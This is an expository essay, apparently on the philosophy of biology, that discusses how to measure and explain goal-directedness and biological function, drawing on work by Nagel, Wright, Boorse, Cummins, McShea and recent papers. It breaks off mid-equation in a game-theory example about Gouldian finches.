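The mouse's goal-directedness toward the cheese is the difference, 0.19. If the mouse always went to the cheese, the second observer could predict its choice with probability 1. The logarithm of 1 is 0, so the score would be 0.69, the maximum for a single choice between two options. The method considers every level of reliability and keeps the one that predicts best, so a system that pursues its goal imperfectly still scores above zero. When the goal is unknown, the method also searches a set of possible goals.

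The score depends on which goal is tested. In a small simulated world, MacDermott and colleagues enlarged the goal area from one square to four and computed the best behaviour for each size. The score for reaching the area fell as the area grew, because more ways of moving would have succeeded. But when they searched for the goal that best predicted the behaviour, the score stayed high. The agent always went to the nearest squares of the area, so the goal of reaching only those squares predicted its moves better than the goal of reaching any square in the area.

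Unlike P, this measure works for avoidance. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese is as predictable as one that always runs toward it, and also scores 0.69. MacDermott and colleagues note that one could give avoidance a minus sign to tell the two apart.

The marble still scores too well. If we treat rolling left or right as its choice, the hypothesis that it wants to reach the bottom predicts that choice perfectly. Gravity predicts it just as well, but the measure compares the goal only with chance. An earlier method by Laurent Orseau and colleagues, which MacDermott and colleagues discuss, instead compares the hypothesis that a system is an agent with a goal with the hypothesis that it is just a device. This comparison is more relevant to the marble, though the answer depends on which devices the observer considers.

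### Can such a score be objective?

The observer also has to choose which variables the goal may concern. If these include the system's own actions, any system with fixed responses gets the maximum score, because we can always take its goal to be doing exactly what it does. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) argues more generally that we can explain every system with inputs and outputs as pursuing some goal. We need a further standard to decide which of these goals are meaningful, and the paper argues that the choice of standard is nearly always arbitrary.

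Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, conclude that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively. In one of their examples, a mouse is in a maze with no cheese. Its behavior cannot affect whether it gets cheese, so it scores 0 whether it searches for cheese or wanders at random. They point out that 0 is also the highest possible score in that maze, so it does not show that the mouse has no interest in cheese. This is correct, but MacDermott and colleagues already treat a low score as a lack of evidence for a goal, not as evidence that there is none. An experimenter can get more evidence by putting cheese in the maze.

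Rajcic and Søgaard also ask how to distinguish the goal of eating cheese from the goal of eating this piece, or of eating it now. This is Scheffler's difficulty of multiple goals again, and swapping the piece or delaying the meal would help to tell these goals apart. They are right that the score describes how well a model fits a system, but the score, like a target state, can depend on the observer's choices and still be a fact about the system.

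A low score can also reflect a lack of ability. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025), by Tom Everitt and colleagues, therefore first tests the abilities that a task requires, then compares a language model's performance with what it could have achieved by using those abilities fully. A score of 0 means that the model did no better than chance, and 1 means that it did as well as it could. By this standard, the person at the metal plate would not get a lower score for failing to head toward heat he could not feel.

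*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) raises the same problem and also examines the model's internal representations. Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that goals leave a recognisable trace inside a system. They trained up to 1,000 small neural networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained a classifier to tell from a network's raw weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than guessing. This is evidence that goals can't be read directly from raw weights, but other ways of examining a network might still work.

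### How much better than blind search?

*Cognition All the Way Down 2.0* (Chis-Ciure and Levin, 2025) compares an organism with a blind search for the same goal. Its measure, K, is the base-10 logarithm of the ratio of the resources the blind search uses to those the organism uses. A K of 2 means that the organism reaches the goal with a hundredth of the resources.

In one of Chis-Ciure and Levin's examples, an amoeba takes about 100 seconds to follow a chemical gradient to food ten cell lengths away. They estimate from measurements of how unguided amoebas crawl that a random search would take between 15,000 and 20,000 seconds, so K is between 2.2 and 2.3. Another common formula for the random search halves the estimated time but lowers K only to between 1.9 and 2.

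The other example is a flatworm in a solution of barium chloride, which destroys its head. Within 37 days the worm grows a new head that tolerates the chemical, and about 2,700 of its genes show changed activity. Chis-Ciure and Levin suppose that tolerance requires the right combination of ten of these genes. There are about 5.6 × 10²⁷ such combinations. If 100,000 cells each tried a new combination every 30 hours, they would need about 6 × 10²⁷ seconds to try them all, which gives a K of about 21.

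They regard this estimate as conservative, but it depends heavily on the right combination involving ten genes. With only five, the same calculation would give a K of less than 9, and K would fall further if many different combinations worked. Researchers have tracked amoebas crawling without guidance, but nobody has observed a flatworm trying combinations of genes at random, so the figure of 21 can't be checked against a comparable measurement.

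## What citing a target state explains

Measures such as P, Q and K describe how well a system reaches its target. Biologists who mention a target usually want it to explain something, often a single movement. They say that the animal made the movement because it leads to the target state, even when they know which nerves or chemicals produced it. If the nerves or chemicals already account for the movement, it is not obvious what the target adds.

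### One tumble, explained twice

Suppose an *E. coli* cell is swimming away from a source of sugar when it tumbles. A biochemist would explain the tumble by events inside the cell. Fewer sugar molecules were reaching the cell's receptors, so the receptors switched on an enzyme that added phosphate to a small protein called CheY. The CheY drifted to the motors that turn the cell's long filaments and made some motors reverse, which broke up the bundle of filaments that had been pushing the cell forward. A slower chemical change in the receptors records the concentration over the last few seconds, which allows the cell to respond to a fall in concentration and not just to a low one.

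A biologist might also say that the cell tumbled because tumbling when sugar is getting scarcer leads to sugar. This explanation does not depend on the cell reaching the sugar later, although it can sound as if that future event caused the tumble. If someone sucked the cell into a pipette just after it tumbled, the cell would never reach the sugar, but the explanation would be just as good.

The explanation depends on how tumbles of this kind usually turn out. In a narrow channel, for example, a cell might be equally likely to set off in either direction after each tumble. Because it tumbles sooner when the sugar concentration is falling, its runs might last an average of two seconds toward the sugar and one second away from it. The cell would then gain one second's worth of distance toward the sugar for every three seconds of swimming, even though half of its tumbles would still lead to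 a run the wrong way. The cell's habit of tumbling when the concentration falls leads it to sugar, but this particular tumble may not have helped.

The causes of the tumble all came before it. One was the cell's present disposition to tumble when the concentration falls. Another was the fall itself, which its receptors had recorded. Much further back, ancestors that tumbled in this way left more descendants. In 1969 the biochemist Julius Adler reported that *E. coli* also gathers around some chemicals that it can barely use as food. The tumbles that take it there have the same kinds of causes, even though they lead to almost no food.

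Babcock and McShea (2021), in *An externalist teleology*, quote the biologist John Reiss, who points out that "I went to the store to buy bread" explains a trip without reverse causation, because the shopper's intention came before the trip. Reiss objects to using this kind of explanation in biology because he thinks it would credit nature with intentions. But the bacterium's disposition also comes before the tumble, and it is not an intention.

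### Nagel's translation

In *The Structure of Science* (1961), Nagel argued that we can restate explanations of this kind as ordinary causal ones without losing any content. His standard example was the claim that the function of chlorophyll is to enable plants to carry out photosynthesis. He thought this meant that plants with water, carbon dioxide and sunlight carry out photosynthesis only if they contain chlorophyll. He compared the two statements to "Y is an effect of X" and "X is a cause of Y", which differ only in emphasis.

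We can restate explanations of the water level in a mammal's blood in the same way. "The kidneys removed more water in order to bring the blood back to 90 per cent" becomes three claims. The blood had taken in too much water. Extra work by the kidneys brings such blood back to 90 per cent. If something else had disturbed the level within certain limits, the kidneys or the muscles would have changed in a way that restored it. A physiologist can check each claim without mentioning a goal.

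Nagel considered the objection that, if the two kinds of statement are equivalent, we should be able to turn the laws of physics into statements about goals. Under Boyle's law, halving a gas's volume at a constant temperature doubles its pressure, so the product of pressure and volume stays the same. But no physicist would say that the gas raises its pressure *in order to* keep the product constant. Nagel replied that a goal statement also implies that the system is organised so that its parts can make up for a range of independent disturbances. The gas has no such organisation, so the goal statement is false. The claim about organisation is causal, so we can include it in the translation.

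The reply depends on a sound account of organisation, and Bedau's pendulum examples seriously weakened Nagel's account. But the translation could use the jamming test instead of Nagel's account. If someone held the kidneys at their old rate, the blood would stay diluted for longer.

Another difficulty is that the translation makes chlorophyll necessary for photosynthesis, whereas a system with a target can often reach it in several ways. The philosopher Carl Hempel had raised this objection to functional explanations in 1959. The more ways a system has of reaching its target, the less the target explains which one it used. If we know only that the student with the blocked street was heading for her lecture, we can infer that she probably did something that would get her there, but not that she went by the canal.

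A system's target does help to explain where the system ended up. A complete record of the student's steps along the canal explains how she got to her seat, but it doesn't show that she would also have got there if the canal path had flooded. In 1983 the philosopher Elliott Sober used the term "equilibrium explanation" for an explanation that shows how a system would have reached the same state by different routes. One of his examples was the roughly equal number of males and females in many species. Whichever sex is rarer has more offspring on average, so parents who produce more of that sex gain an advantage, and the ratio tends back toward equality wherever it began. We can therefore understand why the ratio is near equality without knowing its history. We can explain a marble's position at the bottom of a bowl in the same way, so equilibrium explanations do not require regulation.

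### Wright's "because"

Wright's *Teleological Explanations* (1976) contains an analysis of the behaviour itself. A system does B for the sake of G when

B tends to bring about G, and

B occurs because it tends to bring about G.

The second condition refers to a present fact, that B tends to bring about G, rather than to the future state itself. We can test whether the condition holds by changing that fact. If a rat presses a lever because pressing brings food, it should eventually stop when an experimenter disconnects the lever from the food. If we fix a shelf halfway down the bowl, so that rolling down the side no longer takes the marble to the bottom, the marble still rolls down as before and stops at the shelf. Its rolling never depended on leading to the bottom, so on Wright's analysis it did not roll for the sake of getting there.

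The test gives a less simple answer for the bacterium. If an experimenter moved the sugar so that tumbling no longer helped, the cell would keep tumbling, because it does not learn from the results. The dependence appears only over generations, because cells that tumbled when the sugar thinned out found more food and so became more common. Wright's "because" therefore covers different processes, including learning in the rat and natural selection in the bacterium. He also gave a parallel analysis of biological functions.

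Wright's analysis covers people and bacteria with a single formula, but it makes a bacterium's goal depend on its ancestry. Tugby notes that philosophers in Nagel's tradition treat directedness as a present property of a system, so a suitably organised system could have it even if it arose by accident. A cell that formed by chance and matched an ordinary *E. coli* molecule for molecule would swim to the sugar just as well. It would have a target state from the start by the behavioural definition, but on Wright's analysis its first tumbles would not be for the sake of anything.

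Wright's conditions may also admit too many cases. In 1992 Bedau described a stick that floats down a stream, lodges against a rock and stays there because its position creates a backwash that pins it in place. Both conditions seem to hold, since creating the backwash tends to keep the stick pinned, and the stick keeps creating it because it is pinned. But nobody thinks the stick makes the backwash in order to stay by the rock. Bedau concluded that Wright's analysis lacks a reference to benefit. One could also say the stick lacks regulation, if no part of it changes in a way that compensates for changes in the current.

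### Does directedness explain anything?

A system's directedness could also be just a pattern for biologists to explain. DiFrisco and Gawne (2025) hold in *Biological agency* (*Journal of Evolutionary Biology*) that the capacity for goal-directed behaviour does not itself explain any biological phenomenon. On their view, feedback mechanisms explain how an organism behaves this way, and natural selection explains why it has those mechanisms.

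Saying that a bacterium reaches the sugar because it is directed at sugar explains a little, since it implies that the bacterium did not get there by luck. This may seem as empty as the explanation in Molière's joke, in which a candidate for a medical degree says that opium puts people to sleep because it has a sleep-inducing power. But the candidate's answer also has some content. It implies that the opium put the patient to sleep, rather than the warm room or the late hour, and that another dose would probably do the same. Biochemists still have to explain how the bacterium reaches the sugar.

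Tugby's suggestion that directedness is a real property of a system belongs to a broader view of dispositions. In an example from the philosopher Alexander Bird, a pile of uranium above a certain mass is disposed to undergo a runaway chain reaction, even when boron rods prevent one by absorbing the radiation. Philosophers who think we cannot reduce such dispositions to statements about what would happen call them powers.

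On this approach, a falcon's directedness is a power it has as a complex system, which it can exercise from many starting points and despite obstacles. Because a power is for a certain outcome whether or not that outcome ever occurs, a falcon that never catches anything can still be directed at prey. Tugby sets out three accounts of what being "for" an outcome is. It might be a physical version of the way thoughts are about things, a relation between properties, or a basic state of being directed at an end. He does not choose among them here or claim to have shown that a reduction is impossible.

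None of the three adds much to our explanation of why the falcon turned left. If being directed at an end is basic, citing it only names what we wanted to understand. Tugby also acknowledges that most or all powers, including salt's power to dissolve, might count as goal-directed if we do not require much plasticity and persistence.

Tugby allows that the powers of a system's parts may ground its directedness, but says that grounding is different from reduction. That may be so, but it is hard to think of an experiment that could distinguish the two. Bourrat and Barron (2026), in *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization*, reject any teleology that physics and chemistry could not account for even in principle. They accept a weaker kind, in which talk of goals describes at a higher level what lower-level processes do. An account of target states needs only this weaker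 kind and the ordinary idea that things have dispositions.

### Guidance from a larger field

A disposition to return does not by itself explain how a system can find its way back from anywhere it may have wandered. The biologist Daniel McShea proposed an answer in 2012, known as field theory, which Babcock and McShea (2023) develop in *Goal Directedness and the Field Concept*. They argue that a goal-directed system is always inside something larger, a field, that guides it from wherever it happens to be. A sea turtle returning to the beach where it hatched follows the Earth's magnetic field, which can still direct it back if a current carries it off course. A chemical gradient guides a bacterium in a similar way. The future has no causal role in this account, because the field already extends over the places that the system might reach.

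The theory divides each case into three levels, with the goal-directed system in the middle, the field above it, and the system's internal mechanisms below. Babcock and McShea say that the mechanisms are crucial but that only the field directs. They cite experiments on dung beetles, which roll their balls in a straight line away from the dung pile so that other beetles cannot steal them. Beetles that could see the Milky Way kept a straight course, but beetles lost their way when researchers fixed small shields over their heads to block the night sky. Studying only a beetle's nerves and legs would not reveal that it was steering by the Milky Way.

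In their earlier paper, Babcock and McShea trace the usual resistance to this idea to Aristotle, who held that living things have an internal source of change, whereas a craftsman directs artefacts from outside. They think this view led people to posit mysterious inner natures, and that living things are also directed from outside. "Outside" here means outside the thing that the field guides. For example, cells in an embryo follow chemical gradients that are inside the embryo but extend beyond any one cell. They interpret Levin's two-headed flatworms similarly, saying that a lasting change to an electrical field in the body directed the tissue to grow a second head.

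Almost anything can be a field if it surrounds a system and consistently affects it. Babcock and McShea include the sloping bank of a lake, which directs rain into the water, and the wants and intentions that guide people's behaviour. They also include the mosquitoes of the Alaskan Arctic, which weigh roughly 96 million pounds in total at their summer peak and can take up to 300 millilitres of blood a day from one caribou. No single insect moves a herd, but the herd drifts toward places with fewer mosquitoes, much as a cell moves along a chemical gradient. A ball rolling to the bottom of a bowl is also goal-directed, though only minimally.

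The theory explains well how return is possible, but it has trouble explaining which state a system returns to. Two turtles that hatched on different beaches may start from the same patch of sea, in the same magnetic field, and swim in different directions. Something in each turtle must help determine its target. Two beetles can also leave a dung pile in opposite directions under the same sky. The Milky Way helps each beetle keep its course, but it does not determine which course is the target. Babcock and McShea accept that a field is not sufficient for goal-directedness, since the Milky Way surrounds countless things it does not guide. But their further claim that the field does all the directing seems too strong.

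García-Valdecasas (2025), in *Living systems are targeted*, objects that field theory counts too many physical processes as teleological. He distinguishes terminal processes from targeted ones. Terminal processes run toward greater entropy, as when a hot stone cools to the temperature of its surroundings. Targeted processes use this tendency to keep a system away from equilibrium. An animal, for example, maintains its own order by breaking down food and releasing heat and waste, which increases the entropy around it. He adds that living systems produce their own sources of guidance and are directed at themselves as well as at external fields, which he says field theory misses because it models everything on artefacts.

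To the general charge that their idea of a field is too permissive, Babcock and McShea reply that biologists and philosophers apply the idea of a mechanism just as widely, and it is still useful. This is fair as a defence of the word "field", but a mechanism need not be goal-directed, so applying that idea widely doesn't imply that everything with a mechanism has a goal. They also say that goal-directedness comes in degrees and that the ball has very little of it because it is so simple. But a marble sinking through syrup gets a perfect score on both measures that McShea developed with Lee. If the marble is only minimally goal-directed, Babcock and McShea need another measure, presumably of complexity.

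Field theorists can point out that an embryo's own cells produce its chemical gradients, which still guide each cell from outside. They could also accept García-Valdecasas's distinction, as he recommends, and treat targeted processes as a special class. But his distinction would not separate regulation from settling, because the room with the fixed heater also stays out of balance with its surroundings, though it merely settles. If we also require the system to produce its own guidance, we exclude that room, but also the thermostat and the target-seeking torpedo, which do regulate. His distinction is more useful for separating living systems from the rest, and it is close to the view that organisms have goals because they maintain themselves.

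### The case against "agency"

DiFrisco and Gawne mainly criticise biologists who call all organisms agents. By biological agency they mean a capacity for goal-directed, self-determining activity that neither mechanisms nor natural selection can explain. They recognise only two kinds of goal-directedness, adaptation and the mental representation of goals, and perhaps very few lineages have the second. Apart from these, they argue, yeast, ferns and mammals share nothing that biologists need the word "agency" to describe.

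DiFrisco and Gawne support this with laboratory examples. When glucose is scarce and lactose is present, *E. coli* switches on a group of genes that lets it digest lactose. They prefer to describe this as a system with more than one stable state, rather than as the bacterium's choice, because the first description connects it to models researchers can test. Some chemical reactions also switch between stable patterns, and nobody calls them agents. To explain why a wound heals, researchers study clotting, inflammation and cell division. Saying that the body has the goal of healing would not help them explain this, or predict when healing will go wrong and produce a tumour.

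In *A response to 'Biological agency'*, the science writer Philip Ball replies that agency was never meant to compete with such explanations, or at least that many who use the word do not mean it to. He compares it to photosynthesis, a name for something that plants really do and that chemistry explains. He also argues that adaptation helps us predict very little about a particular hunt. From it we can predict that foxes chase hares and hares run away, but not whether a well-fed fox will bother, or when the hare will turn. This is right, but the word "agency" does not help us predict the turn either. We would need facts about the hare's tiredness, the terrain and its distance from the fox. The dispute continues, and Quanta Magazine (2026) reported DiFrisco's concern that applying a psychological concept to all of life risks attributing a hidden self-awareness to it.

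The most important argument about target states concerns persistence and plasticity. DiFrisco and Gawne point out that multicellular animals and plants tend toward death from many starting points and despite many disturbances, and that living things tend to stay in contact with the ground, yet it would be silly to call either a goal. These examples refute the claim that every stable end is a goal, but they don't meet the stricter test for regulation. When a doctor prevents one death, nothing in the patient's body changes in order to bring about another. DiFrisco and Gawne also mention *Antechinus*, a genus of small marsupials whose males mate so frantically that they die soon after the breeding season. Males lived longer when experimenters kept them from mating. If the animal regulated toward death, we would expect some other process to make up for the missing exertion.

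They also argue that attributing a goal is circular unless we can link the goal to something other than the outcome we want to explain. If a stem cell fails to specialise and dies, they ask, was dying its goal? *Was the Watchmaker Blind?* is open to this objection because it defines a goal as the situation toward which an agent's action leads, so whatever happens could be the goal. As with the rabbit's red cells, we avoid circularity by naming the target before the test. We can use one set of trials to identify the target and another to test it, just as physicists work out an object's mass from one collision and use it to predict the next.

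### Perturbations nobody has tried

Citing a target state is therefore justified when it lets us predict how a system will respond to perturbations that nobody has tried on it yet. DiFrisco and Gawne set a similar condition. They say that defenders of inherent goals would have to show that these goals sometimes differ from the ones natural selection produces, and presumably that the two lead to different predictions.

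One of DiFrisco and Gawne's own examples comes close to meeting it. Some insects lay their eggs on glass panes and car bonnets, apparently mistaking these surfaces for water. Selection favoured laying eggs in water, but experiments with panes and ponds might show that the insect's target is a shiny horizontal surface, just as a lamp beside a thermostat can show that the target is the temperature of the sensor. We could then predict that the insect will skip a pond dulled by leaves and lay on a car parked nearby. DiFrisco and Gawne explain such mistakes by past selection together with a change in the environment. That may correctly explain how the insect came to behave this way, but to predict its next choice we need to know what it responds to now.

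Two systems with the same evolutionary history can also have different targets. A patient with fever and a patient with heatstroke inherited the same kind of temperature control, but a nurse who knows which one has the fever can predict that wet towels will make only that patient shiver more. Levin's two-headed worms and their untreated relatives are another example. DiFrisco and Gawne could reply that a difference in mechanism explains each case, and they do allow that goal-directedness may come from selection together with feedback mechanisms. On that reading, they don't object to target states themselves. We can often find a target before we know the mechanism, and we then know what the mechanism has to account for.

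Fulda's *Naturalizing Biological Agency* proposes two standards for a scientific account of agency: causal location and explanatory indispensability. A target state meets the first through the system's present dispositions. It probably does not meet the second if "indispensable" means that no chemical explanation, however complete, could replace it. In practice, we rarely have a complete one. Bourrat and Barron note that a full mechanical explanation of the heart would fill a book, with sections on fluid flow, muscle and nerve, while "the heart is for pumping blood" is often enough. They add that thinking in terms of goals helps biologists come up with hypotheses to test.

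Such predictions become unreliable when a perturbation differs too much from the ones observers have tried. Nobody could have predicted that losing the fore legs would leave Russell's dung beetles helpless just by seeing how well they coped without their other legs. We would also have to know how a beetle uses each leg. DiFrisco and Gawne make a similar point about tumours. We cannot predict which damage to the cells will stop a wound from closing properly just by knowing that wounds usually close.

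A plausible goal can also mislead biologists for a long time. Bourrat and Barron describe the old belief that worker bees exist to serve the queen and raise her offspring. The belief made sense of much of what the workers do, but it hid how much they collectively control her.

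## Target states and biological functions

Biologists ask what a part is for more often than they ask what a whole animal is heading toward. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy collects typical examples. In the seventeenth century, the physician William Harvey wrote that the chief function of the heart is to pump blood through the arteries. More recent researchers have asked whether gazelles leap to show a predator that they have seen it, and whether the early feathers of dinosaurs served for display or for warmth. None of these examples mentions a state that a system restores after a disturbance, and researchers can't test for such a state in dinosaurs because they can't disturb an extinct animal. An account of target states might therefore seem to miss most of what biologists mean by purpose.

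A part can have a function without restoring anything. When a person stands up, blood pressure drops briefly. Sensors in the arteries respond to the drop, and the brain stem speeds up the heart and narrows the blood vessels until the pressure recovers. Surgeons cut a heart's nerves when they transplant it, so a transplanted heart hardly speeds up in the first seconds after standing. It still pumps blood, and that is still its function. Tugby mentions coat pegs and fridge magnets in *Teleology*, which have functions although they are too simple to pursue a goal.

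A system can also restore a state even if none of its parts has the function of restoring it. Many species return to roughly equal numbers of males and females, but no organ in these animals has the function of keeping the numbers equal.

### Parts that contribute to a target

Nagel thought that when we say what a part is for, we presuppose that the whole system has a goal and that the part contributes to it. The philosopher Christopher Boorse turned this into a definition in 1976: a part performs the function Z at a given time if it is then doing Z and this contributes causally to a goal of a goal-directed system. If we take the goals to be target states, this goal-contribution view implies that the transplanted heart has the function of pumping because pumping helps the body restore its temperature and the oxygen in its blood, whether or not the heart restores anything by itself. In an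 example from Adams, the moon does not have the function of moving the tides, because no system has the tides as its goal.

The view also lets us use the jamming test to find functions, by checking whether the system still restores its target when we block something a part does. If someone holds the metal strip in a thermostat straight, the heater stops responding to the temperature, so the strip's bending contributes to restoring the target. The click that the strip makes doesn't contribute, because muffling it doesn't change the room's temperature.

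This experiment reveals less the better a system compensates. If a surgeon removes one of a healthy person's kidneys, the other grows and takes over much of its work, and the water in the blood still returns to its usual level. Nagel requires that a part be necessary, so on his account neither kidney would have a function. Boorse requires only that the part be contributing at the time, so on his account both kidneys have a function before the surgery.

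Boorse also distinguishes performing a function from having one. A book in a soldier's pocket performs the function of protecting him if it happens to stop a bullet, but it does not have that function because it does not protect him regularly. For Boorse, pumping is a function of hearts because hearts typically contribute to survival or reproduction by pumping, in animals of the same species, sex and age group. A part can also contribute to several systems at once, so we have to say which system we mean. A bird that eats insects keeps itself alive, but it may also keep the insect population steady.

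### Heart sounds and bee stings

The heart makes a thudding noise as it pumps blood, and doctors listen to the noise to find faulty valves. Most people would say that the noise is useful but is not what the heart is for. On the goal-contribution view, the noise has no function when nobody is listening, because the body would restore its oxygen and temperature just as well if the heart were silent. But when a doctor hears a murmur and treats the patient, the noise contributes to the patient's survival, so the heart is performing a function by making it, according to Boorse's definition.

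Boorse can say that hearts do not *have* this function, because doctors hear very few of the beats that keep people alive. But Neander pointed out that such frequencies can change. If most people came to wear glasses, supporting glasses would become a normal function of the nose. Tugby reports that Boorse accepted this and compared it to sea turtles digging holes for their eggs with their flippers, which is surely a function of the flippers now, even if they evolved for something else.

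A better answer for heart sounds is to ask which system restores the target. The patient, the doctor and the stethoscope together form a system that uses the noise as a signal, much as a thermostat uses the temperature of its sensor. The patient's body alone does not use the noise, so the noise has a function only in the larger system. This answer doesn't help with noses that hold up glasses, because someone who wears glasses to read is pursuing a goal of her own. A defender of the view probably has to follow Boorse on that case.

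Some traits serve reproduction at the organism's expense. When a worker honeybee stings a bear, the barbed sting stays in the bear's skin and tears out of the bee, which dies. Stinging therefore cannot contribute to any state that the bee's body restores. But the colony also restores states. Workers fan their wings when the nest is too hot and shiver when it is too cold, and the sting helps to protect that nest. A solitary animal can also have targets other than its own upkeep. Russell's flicker kept laying while someone kept taking its eggs, so its ovary was contributing to a target even though laying depleted the bird's reserves.

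These cases are harder for Boorse than they first appear, because he took an organism's ultimate goals to be survival and reproduction. The flicker experiment suggests a different target, a certain number of eggs in the nest. Similarly, a small bird will go on feeding a cuckoo chick in its nest, and an experimenter who moved chicks around would probably conclude that the bird's target was a fed chick, whoever the parents were. If Boorse insists that the goal is really reproduction, he needs a reason that does not come from the bird's behaviour. The obvious reason is that natural selection favoured such behaviour because it led to offspring, but then selection helps determine the goal. Tugby notes that Boorse says little about what makes something a goal.

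### A leak and a capacity

Wright's analysis of function, published in 1973, does not mention goals. The function of X is Z if

X is there because it does Z, and

Z is a result of X's being there.

A thing's function can be defined as the effect that explains why the thing is there. On this definition, thudding is not a function of the heart, since hearts are not there because they thud. The definition also covers artefacts, since a chair is there because people can sit on it.

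Boorse replied with a story about a scientist who connects a laser to a supply of chlorine gas with a rubber hose. The scientist notices a leak in the hose, but the gas knocks him out before he can mend it. The leak is still there because it releases gas, since he would otherwise have mended it, and the release of gas is a result of the leak. Wright's conditions therefore imply that the function of the leak is to release gas, which is absurd.

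Bedau's stick, pinned to a rock by its own backwash, caused the same problem for Wright's analysis of behaviour. The goal-contribution view excludes the leak because the leak serves no goal of the scientist. The leak has no goal of its own either, because it doesn't regulate anything. It would survive repeated disturbances, since anyone who came to mend it would pass out too, but the gas flows in the same way whether or not someone is approaching, and no part of the apparatus changes to compensate for the attempted repair.

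In 1975 the philosopher Robert Cummins argued that a statement of a part's function should explain how a system does something, not why the part is there. Many single-celled animals have a contractile vacuole, a small sac that collects excess water and expels it. On Cummins's account, expelling water is the vacuole's function because it helps to explain the animal's capacity to get rid of water. The same applies to a car's pistons, which help to explain its capacity to carry people.

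Systems have many capacities, which makes it difficult to say which ones determine the functions of their parts. Cummins noted that the heart's beating keeps the circulatory system from being entirely quiet. If a researcher wants to explain how a chest produces the sounds heard through a stethoscope, the heart's function in that explanation is to thud. Allowing only capacities that are themselves functions leads to a regress, because the heart's function then depends on the function of the circulatory system, which depends on the function of something larger, and so on. Cummins stopped the regress by letting the researcher choose which capacity to analyse. A target state could stop it without relying on the researcher's choice, because the state that a whole system restores need not have a function in anything else.

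Cummins's account also leaves no room for malfunction. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, if a heart has a hole in the wall between its chambers and cannot circulate enough blood to sustain life, then on this account it lacks the function of doing so. Cummins was content with this, and it may not matter to a palaeontologist who wants to know what a fossil jaw could do, but a cardiologist wants to say that the heart is failing to perform its function.

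Boorse can say this because the heart belongs to a type whose members typically pump. A wooden spoon can't pump blood either, but it isn't defective, because it belongs to no such type. Suppose an epidemic of pneumonia stopped most people's lungs from supplying enough oxygen. Those lungs would still be failing, even though failure had become typical. Boorse's answer is to count a longer stretch of the species' history, which an estimate cited by Tugby puts at anything from two lifetimes to a thousand years. Dong and Piccinini propose a neater solution in *Rethinking Functions* (2024). They consider only the occasions when lungs do contribute to the organism's goals, and ask what the lungs do then that makes the contribution. This also explains why sperm have the function of fertilising eggs, though hardly any of them succeed.

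### What hearts were selected for

Most philosophers of biology now start from a more specific version of Wright's idea. On the selected-effect account, which Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander developed in the 1980s and 1990s, the function of a trait is the effect for which natural selection favoured it in the past. Christie, Brusse and colleagues, in *Are biological traits explained by their 'selected effect' functions?* (2022), combine the published definitions into one with four conditions. The stripes of zebras, for example, have the function of deterring biting flies if

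ancestral zebras varied in their patterns,

stripes made some of them less likely to be bitten,

those zebras left more offspring as a result than they would have left with another pattern that existed at the time, and

selection for this reason has influenced how common stripes are today.

This account gives the expected answer in most of the cases so far. Ancestral hearts helped their owners reproduce because they pumped, not because they thudded. Even a diseased heart that has never pumped properly has the function of pumping, because it descends from hearts that selection favoured for pumping. The leak in the hose has no ancestors, so it has no function. Neander's definition also counts effects on the reproduction of relatives, who share many of an animal's genes, so the bee's sting can have the function of defending the colony.

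One objection is that Harvey knew the heart's function more than two centuries before Darwin published his theory, so he can't have meant that selection had favoured it. Millikan replies that she is defining a theoretical term for modern biology, not analysing what people have always meant by "function". Chemists similarly defined gold by its atomic number long after jewellers had learned to recognise it. Neander does analyse the word's meaning, but only as biologists use it today.

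Both replies protect the definition, but neither accounts for Harvey's discovery. He worked out what the heart contributes to the movement of the blood by studying the heart's structure and motion. According to the encyclopedia, he never claimed to know the final cause of the circulation. So he could identify the function of the heart without knowing how it had arisen, or even what the circulation was ultimately for. This is easier to explain on Cummins's account or the goal-contribution view.

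Newly arisen traits raise a similar problem for the selected-effect account. Ayala describes a culture of two to three billion *E. coli*, of which twenty to thirty carry a chance mutation that makes them resistant to the antibiotic streptomycin. If the drug is added, only those few survive, and within hours they have billions of resistant descendants. On the selected-effect account, the mutation has no function in the first survivors, although it protects them exactly as it will protect their descendants. A defender of the account can accept this and call the first survivors' protection a lucky accident. That is reasonable if a trait's function has to explain why the trait is there, since the mutation first arose by chance and not because it protected the bacteria.

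Dong and Piccinini give another example, a bacterium that acquires resistance by taking up a gene from a different bacterium. They say that the resistance immediately has a function in the recipient. But the philosopher Fabian Hundertmark replied in the comments on their article that the gene may already have a history of selection in the bacteria it came from. Ayala's mutants are a better example because their resistance has no such history.

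Other new traits arise within a single life, such as a concept that a child has just learned. Justin Garson, a leading defender of the selected-effect account, widened it to cover these traits by counting selection among things that merely persist, such as the connections between nerve cells, only some of which the brain keeps. The wider account then has its own problem of covering too much. *Generalized Selected Effects Functions, the Liberality Problem, and Interspecific Competition* discusses rocks on a beach. Hard rocks outlast soft ones because they resist the waves, so resisting waves might seem to be the function of their hardness. Garson answers that the rocks do not form a population in the right sense, because one rock's survival does not affect another's chances. Bourrat (2021) still finds that the account gives functions to things that do not seem to have any. The ball in the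 bowl is therefore not in itself a reason to prefer selected effects to target states.

### Finches that are their own worst enemies

Defenders of the selected-effect account value it most because, they say, only this account makes a trait's function a causal explanation of why the trait exists. Christie and colleagues argue that the account often fails to provide such an explanation.

Christie and colleagues begin with a case where the functional explanation succeeds. If biting flies always prefer plain animals, striped zebras have more offspring until every zebra is striped, and "stripes deter flies" sums up what happened. Now suppose that the flies evolve too. Most of the animals they feed on are plain, so flies that specialise in plain animals do best, and stripes deter them only because stripes are rare. If stripes became common, the flies would adapt and stripes would attract them.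 All four conditions still hold, and the function of stripes is still to deter flies, but the explanation now leaves out the most important fact, that stripes were rare. Christie and colleagues do not claim that zebras really evolved this way, but similar interactions are common between hosts and parasites.

A real example is the Gouldian finch of northern Australia. Red-headed birds have high levels of testosterone and stress hormones, and they drive black-headed birds away from nest holes. The black-headed birds fight less and put more effort into raising their young. In the wild there are about three black-headed birds for every red-headed one.

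A simple game shows how such a ratio can persist. Suppose two birds meet at a nest hole worth 1 unit of reproductive success. An aggressive bird takes the hole from a peaceful one. Two peaceful birds get half a unit each on average. Two aggressive birds fight, and each has an even chance of winning the hole or suffering an injury that costs 4 units, so each averages (1 − 4)/2, or −1.5. If p is the share of aggressive birds, the average results are

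aggressive: −1.5p + 1(1 − p) = 1 − 2.5p

peaceful: 0.5(1 − p)

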